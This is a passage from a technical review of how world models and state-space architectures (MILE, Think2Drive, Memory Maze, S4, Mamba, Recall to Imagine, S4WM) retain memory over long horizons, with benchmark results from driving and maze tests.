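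In a town and weather absent from its training data, MILE reached a driving score of 61.1 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier method and 88.4 for the expert. The score combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Hu and colleagues then compared recomputing the memory state from the last 12 frames at every step with updating a single state from the start of the drive and never resetting it. The continuous version scored 62.1, against 61.1 for the recomputed one, and ran seven times faster.

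Adding noise to the old state lowered the continuous version's driving score to 48.8, so the policy was using its memory and had not matched the other version by ignoring its past. The drop does not show how far back the memory reached. A version of MILE that saw only one frame scored 59.6, so memory made little difference to the driving score on this test, though it raised the cumulative reward, a finer measure, from 6,630 to 7,621. A network that remembered only the last second could have produced all these results.

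When Hu and colleagues replaced the 512-number state with grids of roughly 40,000 to 160,000 numbers, the car drove worse, and the gap between resetting the state and running continuously became large. They suggest that the models with large states had not learned to discard old information and update what they kept.

Some details never reached the model's state because the image was too coarse. Reducing the resolution from 600 × 960 pixels to 75 × 120 raised the number of red lights the car ran from 0.13 to 3.07 per kilometre, and pedestrian collisions from 0.01 to 0.07 per kilometre.

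To test imagination, the researchers cut off the camera for part of every 2 s and let MILE drive on its own predictions. Performance held up until the blind share reached 30%, or 0.6 s (three steps) at a time. With longer gaps it declined but stayed better than the single-frame version's. The paper also shows 8 s (40-step) rollouts, including one in which the model predicts that a green light will turn red. These rollouts are qualitative examples, and none requires the model to recall an object it can no longer see.

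### Think2Drive and Raw2Drive

Li, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied DreamerV3 to a harder CARLA benchmark with 39 additional kinds of difficult event. Their agent, Think2Drive, trained for three days on one GPU. They stopped the imagined rollouts at 15 steps to limit accumulated error and used the critic to estimate the return beyond that point. The rollouts cover 1.5 s at 10 decisions a second, the rate in the paper's red-light example.

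Think2Drive's input was a set of top-down masks, drawn from the simulator's own records instead of camera images, that showed lanes, road users, obstacles and the state of the traffic lights. For moving objects and lights, it also received masks from 1, 6, 11 and 16 steps earlier, so the input itself covered the last 1.6 s. In one of the test events, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. This is hard for a system that relies on cameras, but the simulator's records include the pedestrian even behind the vehicle. Think2Drive's success in this event is therefore evidence about its planning but provides little evidence about its memory.

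Think2Drive had a driving score of 83.8 on a benchmark that Li and colleagues built themselves. Roach, a policy trained by reinforcement learning without a world model, scored 57.5. A planner that used raw sensor data and learned with Think2Drive's help scored only 36.4. The benchmark's routes are typically under 200 m long, with one type of event each. At 30 km/h, 200 m takes 24 s, less than half the light's cycle. The official training routes average more than 6 km, about 12 minutes at that speed, and contain over 50 events each.

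Training data also affects what such a model learns to remember. Li and colleagues point out that a 10 s red light produces 100 consecutive frames of little value for learning to drive. Their agent therefore trains about half the time on the moments just before an episode ends, which often show a mistake. This makes sense for a planner, but it gives the world model fewer examples of long waits that could teach it signal timing.

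*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing camera input with two world models. The first is trained on privileged data from the simulator, together with a planner, and then helps train the second, which receives raw sensor data. One reason for such indirect routes, according to *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), is that reinforcement learning directly from raw sensors remains unstable and needs a lot of data. With real sensor input, a parked car hides the pedestrian again. A privileged model whose input still includes the pedestrian could, in principle, help the other model learn to keep track of them, much as labels for hidden road users did in *BeyondSight*.

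### Memory Maze

Driving scores are a poor measure of long memory because a car can do well by reacting to what is in front of it. Pasukonis and colleagues designed a test where reacting is not enough. An agent with a first-person view moves through a random 3D maze that contains several coloured objects. The colour of the image's border shows which object to find. When the agent touches the right one, it earns a point and the border changes to another colour. The layout and the objects stay fixed for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers them can go straight to the target. Episodes last from 1,000 steps in the smallest maze to 4,000 in the largest. At four steps a second, that is about 4 to 17 minutes, a range that includes the five-minute drive round the block.

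The human baseline came from one person experienced in first-person games, who played ten episodes at each maze size. An oracle that knew the full layout gave the upper limit. The main agent was DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, trained on 48-step segments, or 12 s of maze time. The original version reset its memory to zero at the start of each segment. Pasukonis and colleagues also trained a version that carried the memory from one segment to the next but still cut the gradient at the boundary. A third agent, IMPALA, used a recurrent network but no world model. Each score is the average number of objects found per episode, after 100 million training steps for the learned agents.

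| | 9 × 9 maze | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, memory reset | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, memory carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, carried over, with object loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

Carrying the memory across segments raised the score by about half in the 11 × 11 maze and almost doubled it in the 13 × 13 maze. Both versions kept their memory for the whole episode during play, so the gain came from training. The network that started every training segment with its memory at zero was never trained to use a memory more than 48 steps old.

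Pasukonis and colleagues tested what the RSSM had stored by training a separate network to read the maze's walls from the model's frozen state. In the small maze, this network classified 94.0% of the tiles correctly when the RSSM had trained with its memory carried over, 89.0% when it had trained with resets, and 84.1% when the state came from a model with no memory. In the largest maze, the figures were 80.5%, 80.0% and 78.7%, so the RSSM had kept almost nothing of the layout beyond what it could currently see.

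The agent in the last row of the table had an extra loss that trained the RSSM to encode where the objects were. This loss used information that a player does not have, so the comparison is not fair, but in the 11 × 11 maze the agent matched the human. Neither the extra loss nor the carried-over memory extended the gradient past 48 steps. Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, name vanishing gradients as the weakness of recurrent world models. These results suggest that part of the shortfall came instead from the resets and from a loss that did too little to train the network to keep the objects' positions. In the largest maze, even the agent with the extra loss scored only 14.7, far below the human's 67.7.

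IMPALA, which has no world model, beat the standard Dreamer agents in the two largest mazes. Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that a policy trained this way keeps only what the task needs, while a world model stores as much of the scene as it can, which may shorten its memory. A driving simulator cannot save memory by dropping detail the task doesn't need, because it has to show the same street when the car returns.

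## How do state-space models hold information for longer, and where do they stop?

The Dreamer agents in the Memory Maze learned from segments of only 48 steps. A GRU has to process a sequence one step at a time, so training on longer segments soon becomes too slow and takes too much GPU memory. Like a GRU, a state-space model (SSM) carries its past in a hidden state of fixed size, but its update is linear. Designers can therefore choose in advance how fast the state fades, and a GPU can process a long training sequence in parallel.

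### From a continuous system to a recurrence

Control engineers use state-space models to describe physical systems that change continuously. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, turned the idea into a neural network layer, S4. It starts from two equations:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here u is the input, h is the hidden state (a list of N numbers) and y is the output. The matrix A governs how the state changes on its own, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads it. Video comes in frames, so the network needs a version that advances one frame at a time. If the input stays constant during each interval Δ, the exact solution is

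h_k = Ā h_{k−1} + B̄ u_k

with Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = A⁻¹(Ā − I)B. This conversion is the zero-order hold. S4 uses a slightly different approximation, but the recurrence has the same form. A layer runs many such systems side by side, one for each feature of the input, then mixes their outputs and passes them through a nonlinear function. Each recurrence is linear, but the whole network is not.

Because Δ is the time that one step covers, engineers can adjust it to suit a new sampling rate without retraining the model. S4 classified raw speech recordings with 98.3% accuracy, and with Δ adjusted it still reached 96.3% on recordings sampled at half the rate. A driving model could in principle move from 10 to 5 frames a second in the same way.

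### Eigenvalues as half-lives

Suppose that A is diagonal and that one of its entries is −a. The corresponding number in the state then keeps a fraction λ = exp(−aΔ) of its old value at each step. These fractions are the eigenvalues of Ā, and each has a half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / (aΔ) steps

With a = 1 and Δ = 0.001, λ is 0.999 and the half-life is 693 steps, or 69 s at 10 frames a second, which is longer than the traffic light's 60 s cycle. With Δ = 0.1, λ is 0.905 and the half-life is 7 steps, or 0.7 s. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) start training with values of Δ spread between 0.001 and 0.1, so a new layer already has memories of many lengths. λ would have to be 0.99977 to keep half of a stored value for the five-minute drive round the block.

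Many SSMs use complex numbers, which make a stored value rotate as it fades. A unit that turns by 0.6° per step completes a circle in 600 steps and could serve as a clock for the traffic light.

The exponential form also eases Zucchet and Orvieto's curse of memory, in which small changes to λ have large effects on a long memory. In the discretised SSM, B̄ shrinks as λ approaches 1, so with a = 1 and B = 1, a constant input of 1 brings the state to 1 whatever Δ is. Training adjusts a and Δ instead of λ, and raising a by 1% shortens the half-life by only about 1%.

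### HiPPO: a summary of the whole input

A state-space model needs more than a long half-life to remember well. Gu, Goel and Ré report that SSMs with a random matrix A performed very poorly, and suggest that their gradients grow or shrink exponentially, as in other recurrent networks. Replacing the random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on a test in which the network reads an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time.

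That matrix comes from Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, who treat memory as a problem of fitting a curve. Take one feature of the video, such as the brightness of the red lamp, and plot it from the start of the drive to the present. The network cannot store the whole curve, so it stores the N coefficients of the polynomial that fits the curve best. Each new frame changes the best fit, but the new coefficients depend only on the old ones and the new value:

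c_{k+1} = (I − M/k) c_k + (1/k) b u_k

The theory determines every entry of M and b. With a single coefficient, the formula gives the average of all inputs so far. Further coefficients record how the signal rose and fell around that average.

Because this version weights the whole past equally, an input from the first second affects the summary as much as one from the last. The gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. After 600 steps it is on the order of 1/600, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a network that keeps 95% of its gradient at each step. In one test, 256 stored numbers were enough to closely reconstruct a signal of a million steps, whereas an LSTM failed at 1,000 steps.

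The test signal had a limited bandwidth, which suits this kind of summary. A polynomial with 64 coefficients can cross zero at most 63 times. That allows about one crossing a second over a 60 s history, or about one every 5 s over five minutes. A pedestrian who is visible for half a second before walking behind the bus would leave only a faint trace. For signals whose rate of change has a limit, the error bound in the HiPPO paper grows in proportion to the length of the history and falls with the square root of the number of coefficients. Keeping the same bound over a history ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as many coefficients, although smoother signals need fewer.

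S4 uses the HiPPO matrix but drops the factor 1/k, so every step applies the same update and old inputs again fade exponentially. The matrix has eigenvalues −1, −2, ..., −N, so the slowest-fading component shrinks by a factor of exp(−Δ) per step. HiPPO therefore gives S4 a good initialization for remembering roughly the last 1/Δ steps, but S4 does not remember the whole history equally.

The initial state matrix affects accuracy even when training can change it. On a task that presents small photographs pixel by pixel, Gu, Goel and Ré found that networks with random and HiPPO matrices all reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points. On Path-X, which asks whether a path connects two markers in an image read as 16,384 successive pixels, S4 scored 88%, while all earlier models had done no better than the 50% expected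 from guessing. At 10 frames a second, 16,384 camera frames would last about 27 minutes, although a pixel carries far less information than a frame.

### Why a linear update allows parallel training

If the state starts at zero, substituting the recurrence into itself gives the output directly:

y_k = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C Ā^j B̄ u_{k−j}

Each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and each weight depends only on how many steps ago the input arrived. This is a convolution, which a GPU can compute for all time steps in parallel. A GRU can't be computed this way because its gates depend on the previous state, so step 500 cannot start until step 499 has finished.

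Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, used another method, the parallel scan. Two linear steps combine into one linear step:

h_2 = Ā² h_0 + (ĀB̄ u_1 + B̄ u_2)

The GPU can compute the scan by merging neighbouring steps in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 1,024 steps needs about ten rounds. The scan also produces the hidden state at every step, which the convolution does not compute.

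During a rollout, the model goes back to the recurrence and does the same amount of work for each new frame, however long the drive has lasted. The larger benefit for learning to remember comes in training. If engineers can train on sequences of 1,000 steps, the gradient can span a traffic light's whole cycle, provided the clip is long enough to include it.

### Mamba: selecting what enters the state

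In S4, every frame enters the state in the same way, whatever it shows. Consider one unit with λ = 0.999 that receives independent random inputs of similar size. An input from 693 steps ago still has half its strength, but the sum of all the inputs varies by about 22 times the typical size of a single one, so the old input is hard to distinguish from the later ones. A layer with many units can separate some of these contributions, up to the number of units it has.

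Gu and Dao address this by letting the network compute Δ, B and C from the current input. In the simplest case, with one number in the state, A = −1 and B = 1, the update becomes

g_t = σ(w u_t + b)

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t u_t

where σ is the sigmoid. This is a gate like those of the GRU, except that it depends only on the current input. When Δ is small, g is near 0 and the state hardly changes. When Δ is large, g is near 1 and the new input replaces the old state. The update is still linear in h, so the parallel scan works, although the convolution does not.

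In one test, the network had to recall symbols scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A plain S4 layer recalled 18.3% correctly, a selective layer 97.0% and the full Mamba network 99.8%. In another test, the network had to name the symbol that had followed a given symbol earlier in the sequence. After training on sequences of 256 symbols, Mamba answered perfectly on sequences of about a million.

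A driving model could use selection to keep its state almost unchanged while a bus fills the camera's view, but it would still have to learn which frames to ignore.

### Recall to Imagine

Samsami and colleagues replaced the GRU in DreamerV3 with a stack of SSM layers and named the resulting agent Recall to Imagine. In DreamerV3, the vector h both carries the past and feeds the networks that predict images and rewards. Recall to Imagine separates these tasks. The SSM layers carry their own state s from step to step and produce h as an output:

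(h_t, s_t) = f(a_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

As before, a is the action and z the sampled description of a frame.

This change alone would not have made training parallel. DreamerV3's encoder computes z_t from both the frame and h_t. To encode frame 100, it needs h_100, which depends on z_99, which depends on h_99, and so on back to the start. Samsami and colleagues therefore removed h from the encoder's input:

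z_t ~ q(z_t | x_t)

where x_t is the camera frame. The network can now encode every frame in a sequence at once, then compute all the memory states with a parallel scan.

The encoder can then no longer use the past to interpret an ambiguous image. If a dark shape appears at the edge of the bus, the encoder cannot use the memory that someone has just walked behind it, although the prediction networks still can. To check whether this hurts performance, the researchers made the same change to DreamerV3, and its scores did not drop. In the Memory Maze, it earned more reward without the link, even though its image error was higher.

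The researchers also gave the policy the SSM's state s, because a policy that used only z and the output h got worse as training in the maze went on. The agent trained for up to 400 million steps or two weeks. Its scores are below, with the human scores from Pasukonis and colleagues' test.

| Maze | Human | Recall to Imagine | Share of human score | Steps needed to pass the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
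| 9 × 9 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 127% | 17 million |
| 11 × 11 | 44.3 | 52.0 | 117% | 66 million |
| 13 × 13 | 55.5 | 58.1 | 105% | 206 million |
| 15 × 15 | 67.7 | 40.9 | 60% | not reached |

Dreamer's scores in the previous section came after 100 million steps, so most scores in the two tables are not directly comparable. The 11 × 11 maze allows a fairer comparison. Recall to Imagine passed the human score there after 66 million steps, while Dreamer with its memory carried over had reached only 31.4 after 100 million.

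Some of this gain probably comes from longer training sequences. Recall to Imagine trained on sequences of 1,024 steps, compared with 48 for Dreamer in the Memory Maze. Samsami and colleagues also tried sequences of 64, 128 and 256 steps, and the maze scores rose with each increase in length. In a simpler test, the first observation of an episode determined the correct final action. Models trained on 64-step sequences failed completely once episodes were longer than that, while models trained on 256 steps still succeeded. A sequence of 1,024 steps covers a whole episode in the smallest maze but only about a quarter of one in the largest, which was the only maze where the agent scored below the human. The largest maze also has more rooms to remember, so these results don't show how much of the shortfall comes from training length.

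The agent still imagined only 15 steps ahead, and in the maze it received a real image at every step, so its scores measure memory for what it has observed. A driving simulator also has to remember across hundreds of frames that it generated itself.

### A separate memory for each part of the image

Recall to Imagine treats each frame as one step of the SSM's sequence. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (Po, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each frame into a grid of tokens and treats each token as a step. Its model generates video by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages.

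The extra tokens shorten the memory, measured in frames. If a frame has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and the SSM reads them all before moving on to the next frame, it returns to the same position in the image after 256 steps, so a half-life of 693 steps lasts 2.7 frames. The block-wise scan of Po and colleagues divides the frame into small blocks and runs a separate SSM scan through time for each. With blocks of 4 × 4 tokens, each scan returns to the same position after 16 steps, and the same half-life lasts 43 frames. Each block also has its own state, so the layer can store more in total.

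The separate scans cannot exchange information, so small blocks make it harder to keep the parts of an image consistent. Po and colleagues use different block sizes in different layers and add attention over a window of about ten recent frames. The model performed much worse with single-token blocks in every layer than with mixed sizes.

The tests used Memory Maze videos. In the retrieval test, the model saw 400 frames of an agent's walk and had to generate the 400 frames of the walk back along the same path. In the reasoning test, it saw 576 frames and had to generate 224 more as the agent moved on through the same maze. Both tests are scored by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely each generated frame matches the real one. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. The last column gives FVD for 560 frames generated after 240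 real ones.

| Model | Retrieval PSNR | Reasoning PSNR | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 192-frame context | 26.4 | 27.1 | 78.9 |
| Mamba-2 only | 20.4 | 26.4 | 163 |
| Mamba-2 with local attention | 19.3 | 27.5 | 45.8 |
| Po and colleagues | 30.8 | 28.2 | 38.9 |
| Transformer, full context | 32.6 | 28.8 | 45.1 |

The model with block-wise scans performed nearly as well as the transformer that could attend to every earlier frame, and its compute per generated frame stayed constant as the video grew. Mamba-2 with local attention had almost the same FVD as the full-context transformer but the worst retrieval score of all, which supports the earlier warning about FVD.

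### Why the model ignored distant frames

Po and colleagues found that even with a state-space architecture, a network trained with diffusion forcing, the standard method, learned to generate frames without using distant ones. Diffusion forcing adds a different random amount of noise to each frame of a clip and trains the network to remove it. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so even a noisy neighbour is usually more useful than a distant frame that is also noisy.

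For half of the training clips, they left the first part, always more than half of the clip, free of noise and computed the loss only on the rest. When the later frames are very noisy, the clean early frames become the best source of information, and the network learns to use them. Without this change, the reasoning score fell from 28.2 to 25.3, which means roughly twice the squared error. The transformer limited to 192 frames scored higher than that.

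A vanishing gradient does not explain this failure. Both versions had the same layers and the same gradient path between distant frames, and they differed only in the noise in their training clips. The network could have learned to remember, but it could reduce its loss almost as well from recent frames. The researchers did not measure the gradients, so this conclusion rests on the comparison between the two versions. It fits the earlier results in which extra labels or an extra loss taught a network to remember hidden road users or the objects in a maze.

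Driving footage probably makes the problem worse. At 10 frames a second, each frame predicts most of the next, and only a few moments in a clip depend on something that happened a minute earlier.

### Where a fixed state runs out

However well it trains, an SSM has a state of fixed size, and that limits what it can recall. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for every model of this kind, including LSTMs and Mamba. Suppose the model reads L random symbols from an alphabet of D and then has to repeat them. There are D^L possible sequences. If the state can take only S different values, the model can give at most S different answers, so

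probability of error ≥ 1 − S / D^L

To copy reliably, the state needs about L · log₂ D bits. Adding more weights or computing longer at each step does not help.

Recall to Imagine's state in the maze tests had five layers of 512 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is at most 81,920 bits. Its description of one frame takes up to 160 bits, so the state could hold at most 512 unrelated frames, or 51 s of driving at 10 frames a second. These limits double if the numbers are complex. The five-minute drive produces 3,000 frames, but successive views of a street have much in common, so a good summary needs far fewer bits than the same number of unrelated frames.

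Trained state-space models recall much less than their states have room to store. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba language models with Pythia, a family of transformers. When given a list of 70 or more names and telephone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than Mamba with 2.8 billion. In a separate copying test, the larger Mamba models did worse than the smallest transformer even though their states had enough bits to store the text.

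The order in which information arrives also matters. When Jelassi and colleagues gave the search key before the sequence, Mamba and LSTM models found the matching item perfectly, even in sequences longer than those in training, because they could discard everything else. When the key came last, the models had to store the whole sequence, and they did poorly on longer ones. Timing a red light is like the first case, since what the network has to track is clear from the start. Remembering the street is like the second, because the simulator has to store every shop front until the car turns back into the street and one of them is needed.

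New input also displaces old input. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) gives the update of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, in which a decay factor a_t between 0 and 1 multiplies the previous state before the layer adds new content. The network computes this factor from the input and applies it to all of that state, so clearing out an old street weakens everything stored with it. If the factor averages 0.9995 over the five-minute drive, 22% of the first view remains at the end. If it stays closer to 1, more of that view survives, but it is mixed with the content of 3,000 later frames. This is in-sequence forgetting, the loss of earlier facts while the network's weights stay fixed.

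Po and colleagues also report that their model cannot make effective use of memory beyond the length of its training clips. Their longest maze clips had 800 frames, and each maze test in the table also adds up to 800. Jelassi and colleagues saw the same kind of limit when they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 symbols. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than that.

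Mamba's success on million-symbol sequences shows that the limit is not universal. On that task, the model had to keep only a small amount of information, and the short training sequences contained complete examples of the task. Remembering a pedestrian hidden behind a bus may meet both conditions. Remembering a street full of shop fronts does not, because the amount of information grows with the length of the drive. Remembering the traffic light takes little storage, but training clips shorter than the light's cycle don't contain a complete example.

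## Which architecture remembers longest when they are tested side by side?

Recall to Imagine used different memory layers from the Dreamer agents and trained on much longer sequences, so their maze scores don't show how much the layers contributed. Two studies each trained competing designs on the same data and tested them the same way, but the studies reached different conclusions. In one, state-space layers remembered far better than a recurrent network or a transformer. In the other, a state-space model generated images no better than those from a transformer limited to the last nine frames.

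### Mazes seen once, then imagined

Deng, Park and Ahn (2023), in *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, built S4WM, a world model that predicts each frame's latent state with a stack of S4 layers. They compared it with an RSSM that carried its memory from one training segment to the next but cut the gradient every 48 steps. They also tested a world model based on Transformer-XL, a transformer that caches its internal values from recent steps, and set the cache to 128 steps to match S4WM's speed and memory use as closely as possible.

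In each test, the model first received the frames a scripted agent saw as it walked through every room of a maze and returned to its starting room. The agent then visited the rooms again in the same order, and the model had to generate what the agent would see from its actions alone. Nothing in the maze moved by itself, so each frame had one right answer. The score was the mean squared error between the generated and real frames, so lower is better. Training used 28,000 episodes per maze, and testing used 1,000 new ones.

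| Maze | Frames watched | Frames imagined | RSSM | Transformer, 128-step cache | S4WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms | 301 | 200 | 62.2 | 62.9 | 27.3 |
| Four Rooms | 501 | 500 | 219.4 | 224.4 | 44.0 |
| Ten Rooms | 1,101 | 900 | 323.1 | 360.4 | 224.4 |

All three models could reconstruct a frame they had just been given, with errors of about 2, so the large errors come from remembering and predicting. In Four Rooms, the RSSM and the transformer got the general layout right but made many mistakes in wall colours, object colours and object positions. Their errors were large within 50 imagined steps. S4WM stayed fairly accurate for all 500 steps, with small errors in object positions.

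The transformer scored poorly because its 128-step cache was too short. The agent repeats its route, so the frame that the model needs in Four Rooms lies about 500 steps back. When Deng and colleagues lengthened the cache to 256 steps, the error fell from 224.4 to 124.4, and at 512 steps it fell to 38.4, slightly better than S4WM. In Ten Rooms, where the first visit lies about 1,000 steps back, even the 512-step cache left an error of 277.6, worse than S4WM's 224.4. Longer caches also made the transformer slower to train and run. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the study as showing that S4 beats transformers at long-term memory, which holds for models that need similar compute but not for a transformer whose cache reaches back to the first visit.

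The choice of state-space layer also made a large difference. With S5, the simplified layer of Smith, Warrington and Linderman, the errors fell to 10.6, 19.2 and 159.2. Letting the encoder use the past when it encodes a new frame lowered S4WM's error in Ten Rooms to 171.1 but slowed training.

The step counts that Guan and colleagues gave for S4WM come from these mazes. The 500 steps of good quality are the imagined part of Four Rooms. The decline beyond 1,000 steps is not a measured threshold. Deng and colleagues found that every model struggled in Ten Rooms, which has longer sequences but also more than twice as many rooms to remember, so the decline may be due as much to the amount of information as to the time that passed. None of these tests involved a road or another moving agent.

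### Position, updates and recall on cue

Deng and colleagues also tested reward prediction in a simple two-dimensional world. A coloured square in a room at one end of a corridor shows the agent which of two squares at the other end will earn a reward. Objects of random colours fill the corridor as distractions. The model first observes the agent exploring, then has to predict from the agent's actions alone whether it will be rewarded. S4WM was right every time, even in the longest corridor, with 799 observed steps and 201 imagined ones. The RSSM and the transformer scored between 48% and 53%, about chance.

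When the transformer had access to every frame, it predicted the reward perfectly in the shortest corridor but only about half the time in the longest. During imagination, both weaker models failed mainly because they lost track of the agent's position, which makes a model predict the wrong reward even if it has retained the colour. Similarly, a driving simulator might retain a street but show it at the wrong moment because its estimate of how far the car has travelled is wrong.

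In another task, the models had to update their memory as an agent collected keys, each of which opened one door of its colour and was then used up. With seven keys and 654 imagined steps, the error was 0.10 for S4WM, 9.24 for the transformer and 6.28 for the RSSM. This task is more like remembering a traffic light than a street, because the model has to change a stored fact according to a rule.

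Attention did better on the teleport task, which tests a different kind of recall. The agent jumps to a random moment in its past and repeats its actions from there, and the model must work out where the agent has landed by comparing up to 20 new frames with its memory. In Two Rooms, the transformer with the 128-step cache did best and recalled the scene even without the new frames. S4WM did best in Four Rooms and Ten Rooms, but a transformer with a 512-step cache overtook it in Ten Rooms. A similar problem arises when a simulated car turns into a known street from an unexpected direction, because the current camera view determines which part of the past is relevant.

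Language models show the same pattern. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) summarises tests by Waleffe and colleagues on models with 8 billion parameters. Pure Mamba models matched transformers on standard language tasks but did much worse at recalling associated items. Hybrid models with attention in only 7–8% of their layers closed the gap.

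A model may also store more than its output shows. Deng and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the maze's walls from each model's output and its description of the current frame. In a small maze, the network got 95.0% of the walls right when reading from the RSSM but only 88.4% when reading from S4WM. They suspected that S4WM kept the layout in its layers' hidden states, which were too large to feed to the network. When they switched to S5, which has a much smaller hidden state, and read from that state directly, the score rose to 98.3%. This agrees with Samsami and colleagues' finding that a policy needs access to the hidden state in memory tasks.

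### Twenty ways to add memory to a transformer

*On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025) starts with a small transformer that predicts the next frame from the last nine, so its training window is 10 frames. The study was posted in December 2025, and a later revision combines four ways of storing the past with five ways of feeding it to the transformer, averaging results over three training runs for each combination.

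The four stores are a cache of the 10 most recent frame encodings, a Mamba layer, Titans (a small network that keeps adjusting its own weights as it reads) and a matrix LSTM. The matrix LSTM replaces the LSTM's list of memory cells with a matrix C:

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here f and i are the forget and input gates, v is the content to store and k is a key that labels it. To read the memory, the network multiplies the matrix by a query q:

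C_t q = Σ_j F_j i_j (k_j · q) v_j

F_j is the product of the forget gates since step j. The better a stored key matches the query, the more strongly its content appears in the result. The matrix LSTM therefore retrieves information by content, as attention does, but older entries fade and all entries share one fixed-size matrix.

Laird and Clark used the same kind of two-room maze as Deng and colleagues. They measured image quality with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They also measured latent error by decoding each prediction into an image, encoding that image again and calculating its distance from the encoding of the real frame, so lower values are better. The table shows selected combinations. "Prepended" means that the transformer attends to the memory alongside the recent frames, and "added" means that the network adds the memory to its internal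 values. LoRA uses the memory to make small changes to the attention queries.

| Model | SSIM, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Latent error, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer alone | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.539 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| Cache, prepended | 0.736 | 0.662 | 0.523 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 2.06 |
| Mamba, LoRA | 0.709 | 0.644 | 0.583 | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.76 |
| Mamba, added | 0.696 | 0.544 | 0.320 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 3.18 |
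| Titans, added | 0.677 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Matrix LSTM, prepended | 0.783 | 0.665 | 0.504 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| Matrix LSTM, added | 0.760 | 0.699 | 0.584 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

At 10 steps, the matrix LSTM with prepended memory had the best image quality, with an SSIM of 0.783 against 0.703 for the transformer alone. Laird and Clark had expected the cache to do well because it keeps the frames uncompressed. At 50 steps, the matrix LSTM with prepended memory scored below the plain transformer, with an SSIM of 0.504 against 0.539, and had the second-highest latent error in the table.

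The matrix LSTM kept its lead at 50 steps only when the network added the memory to its internal values. Even then, it only matched Mamba with LoRA on SSIM, and its lead over the plain transformer was only slightly larger than the uncertainty from three runs. Titans had the lowest latent error.

Laird and Clark also trained a pure Mamba network of about the same size as the transformer. At all three horizons, its image quality was level with the plain transformer's or slightly worse, but its latent error was lower. In a 20-step example, its images drifted towards a uniform colour. Laird and Clark suggest that Mamba kept a more consistent description of the scene but was worse at turning it into a sharp picture.

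The scores changed considerably between the study's first version and its revision. The first version did not include the matrix LSTM, and the prepended cache ranked first, with an SSIM of 0.820. Prepended Mamba also beat the plain transformer, 0.749 to 0.700. In the revision, the cache scores 0.736 and Mamba scores 0.694, just below the plain transformer. The revision changed the image decoder and averaged three runs, so the cause of the shift is unclear. The cache's score fell by 0.084, slightly more than the matrix LSTM's lead over the plain transformer in the revised table.

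### Why the studies disagree

The two tests differ by roughly a factor of 10 in how far back the model has to remember. In Four Rooms, it needed frames from about 500 steps earlier. According to Laird and Clark's main text, their model first watches the sequence that it will later generate, but according to their appendix, it sees nine real frames before it starts generating. Either way, no frame that it has to recall is more than 59 steps old. A hidden state that keeps 98% of its content at each step still has 30% after 59 steps but only 0.004% after 500, so S4's slow decay helps much less in Laird and Clark's test.

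The training differed just as much. Laird and Clark trained on windows of 10 frames, passed the hidden state from one window to the next and cut the gradient at each boundary. The gradient therefore could not train the Mamba layer to store anything for longer than 10 frames. S4WM was trained without such cuts. Samsami and colleagues' tests with short training sequences suggest that this difference matters a great deal. Laird and Clark did not train any model on longer windows, so this explanation has not been tested directly. The cut also can't explain why the matrix LSTM beat Mamba, because both were trained with it.

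How a model processes each frame seems to matter more than whether it uses S4 or Mamba, since Po and colleagues' Mamba-2 model also recalled distant frames. S4WM processes each frame as one step. Laird and Clark's pure Mamba network halves a 64 × 64 image three times and processes the resulting 8 × 8 grid as a sequence of 64 patches, so its memory lasts for far fewer frames. Po and colleagues' block-wise scans reduce this problem.

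Laird and Clark's explanation is that Mamba's state is diagonal, so each channel is updated separately. They prove that such a state cannot return content from one channel in response to a query in another, whereas the matrix LSTM can. The proof covers only the recurrence. A complete Mamba layer also mixes the channels before and after it, so the proof doesn't establish a limit for the whole network.

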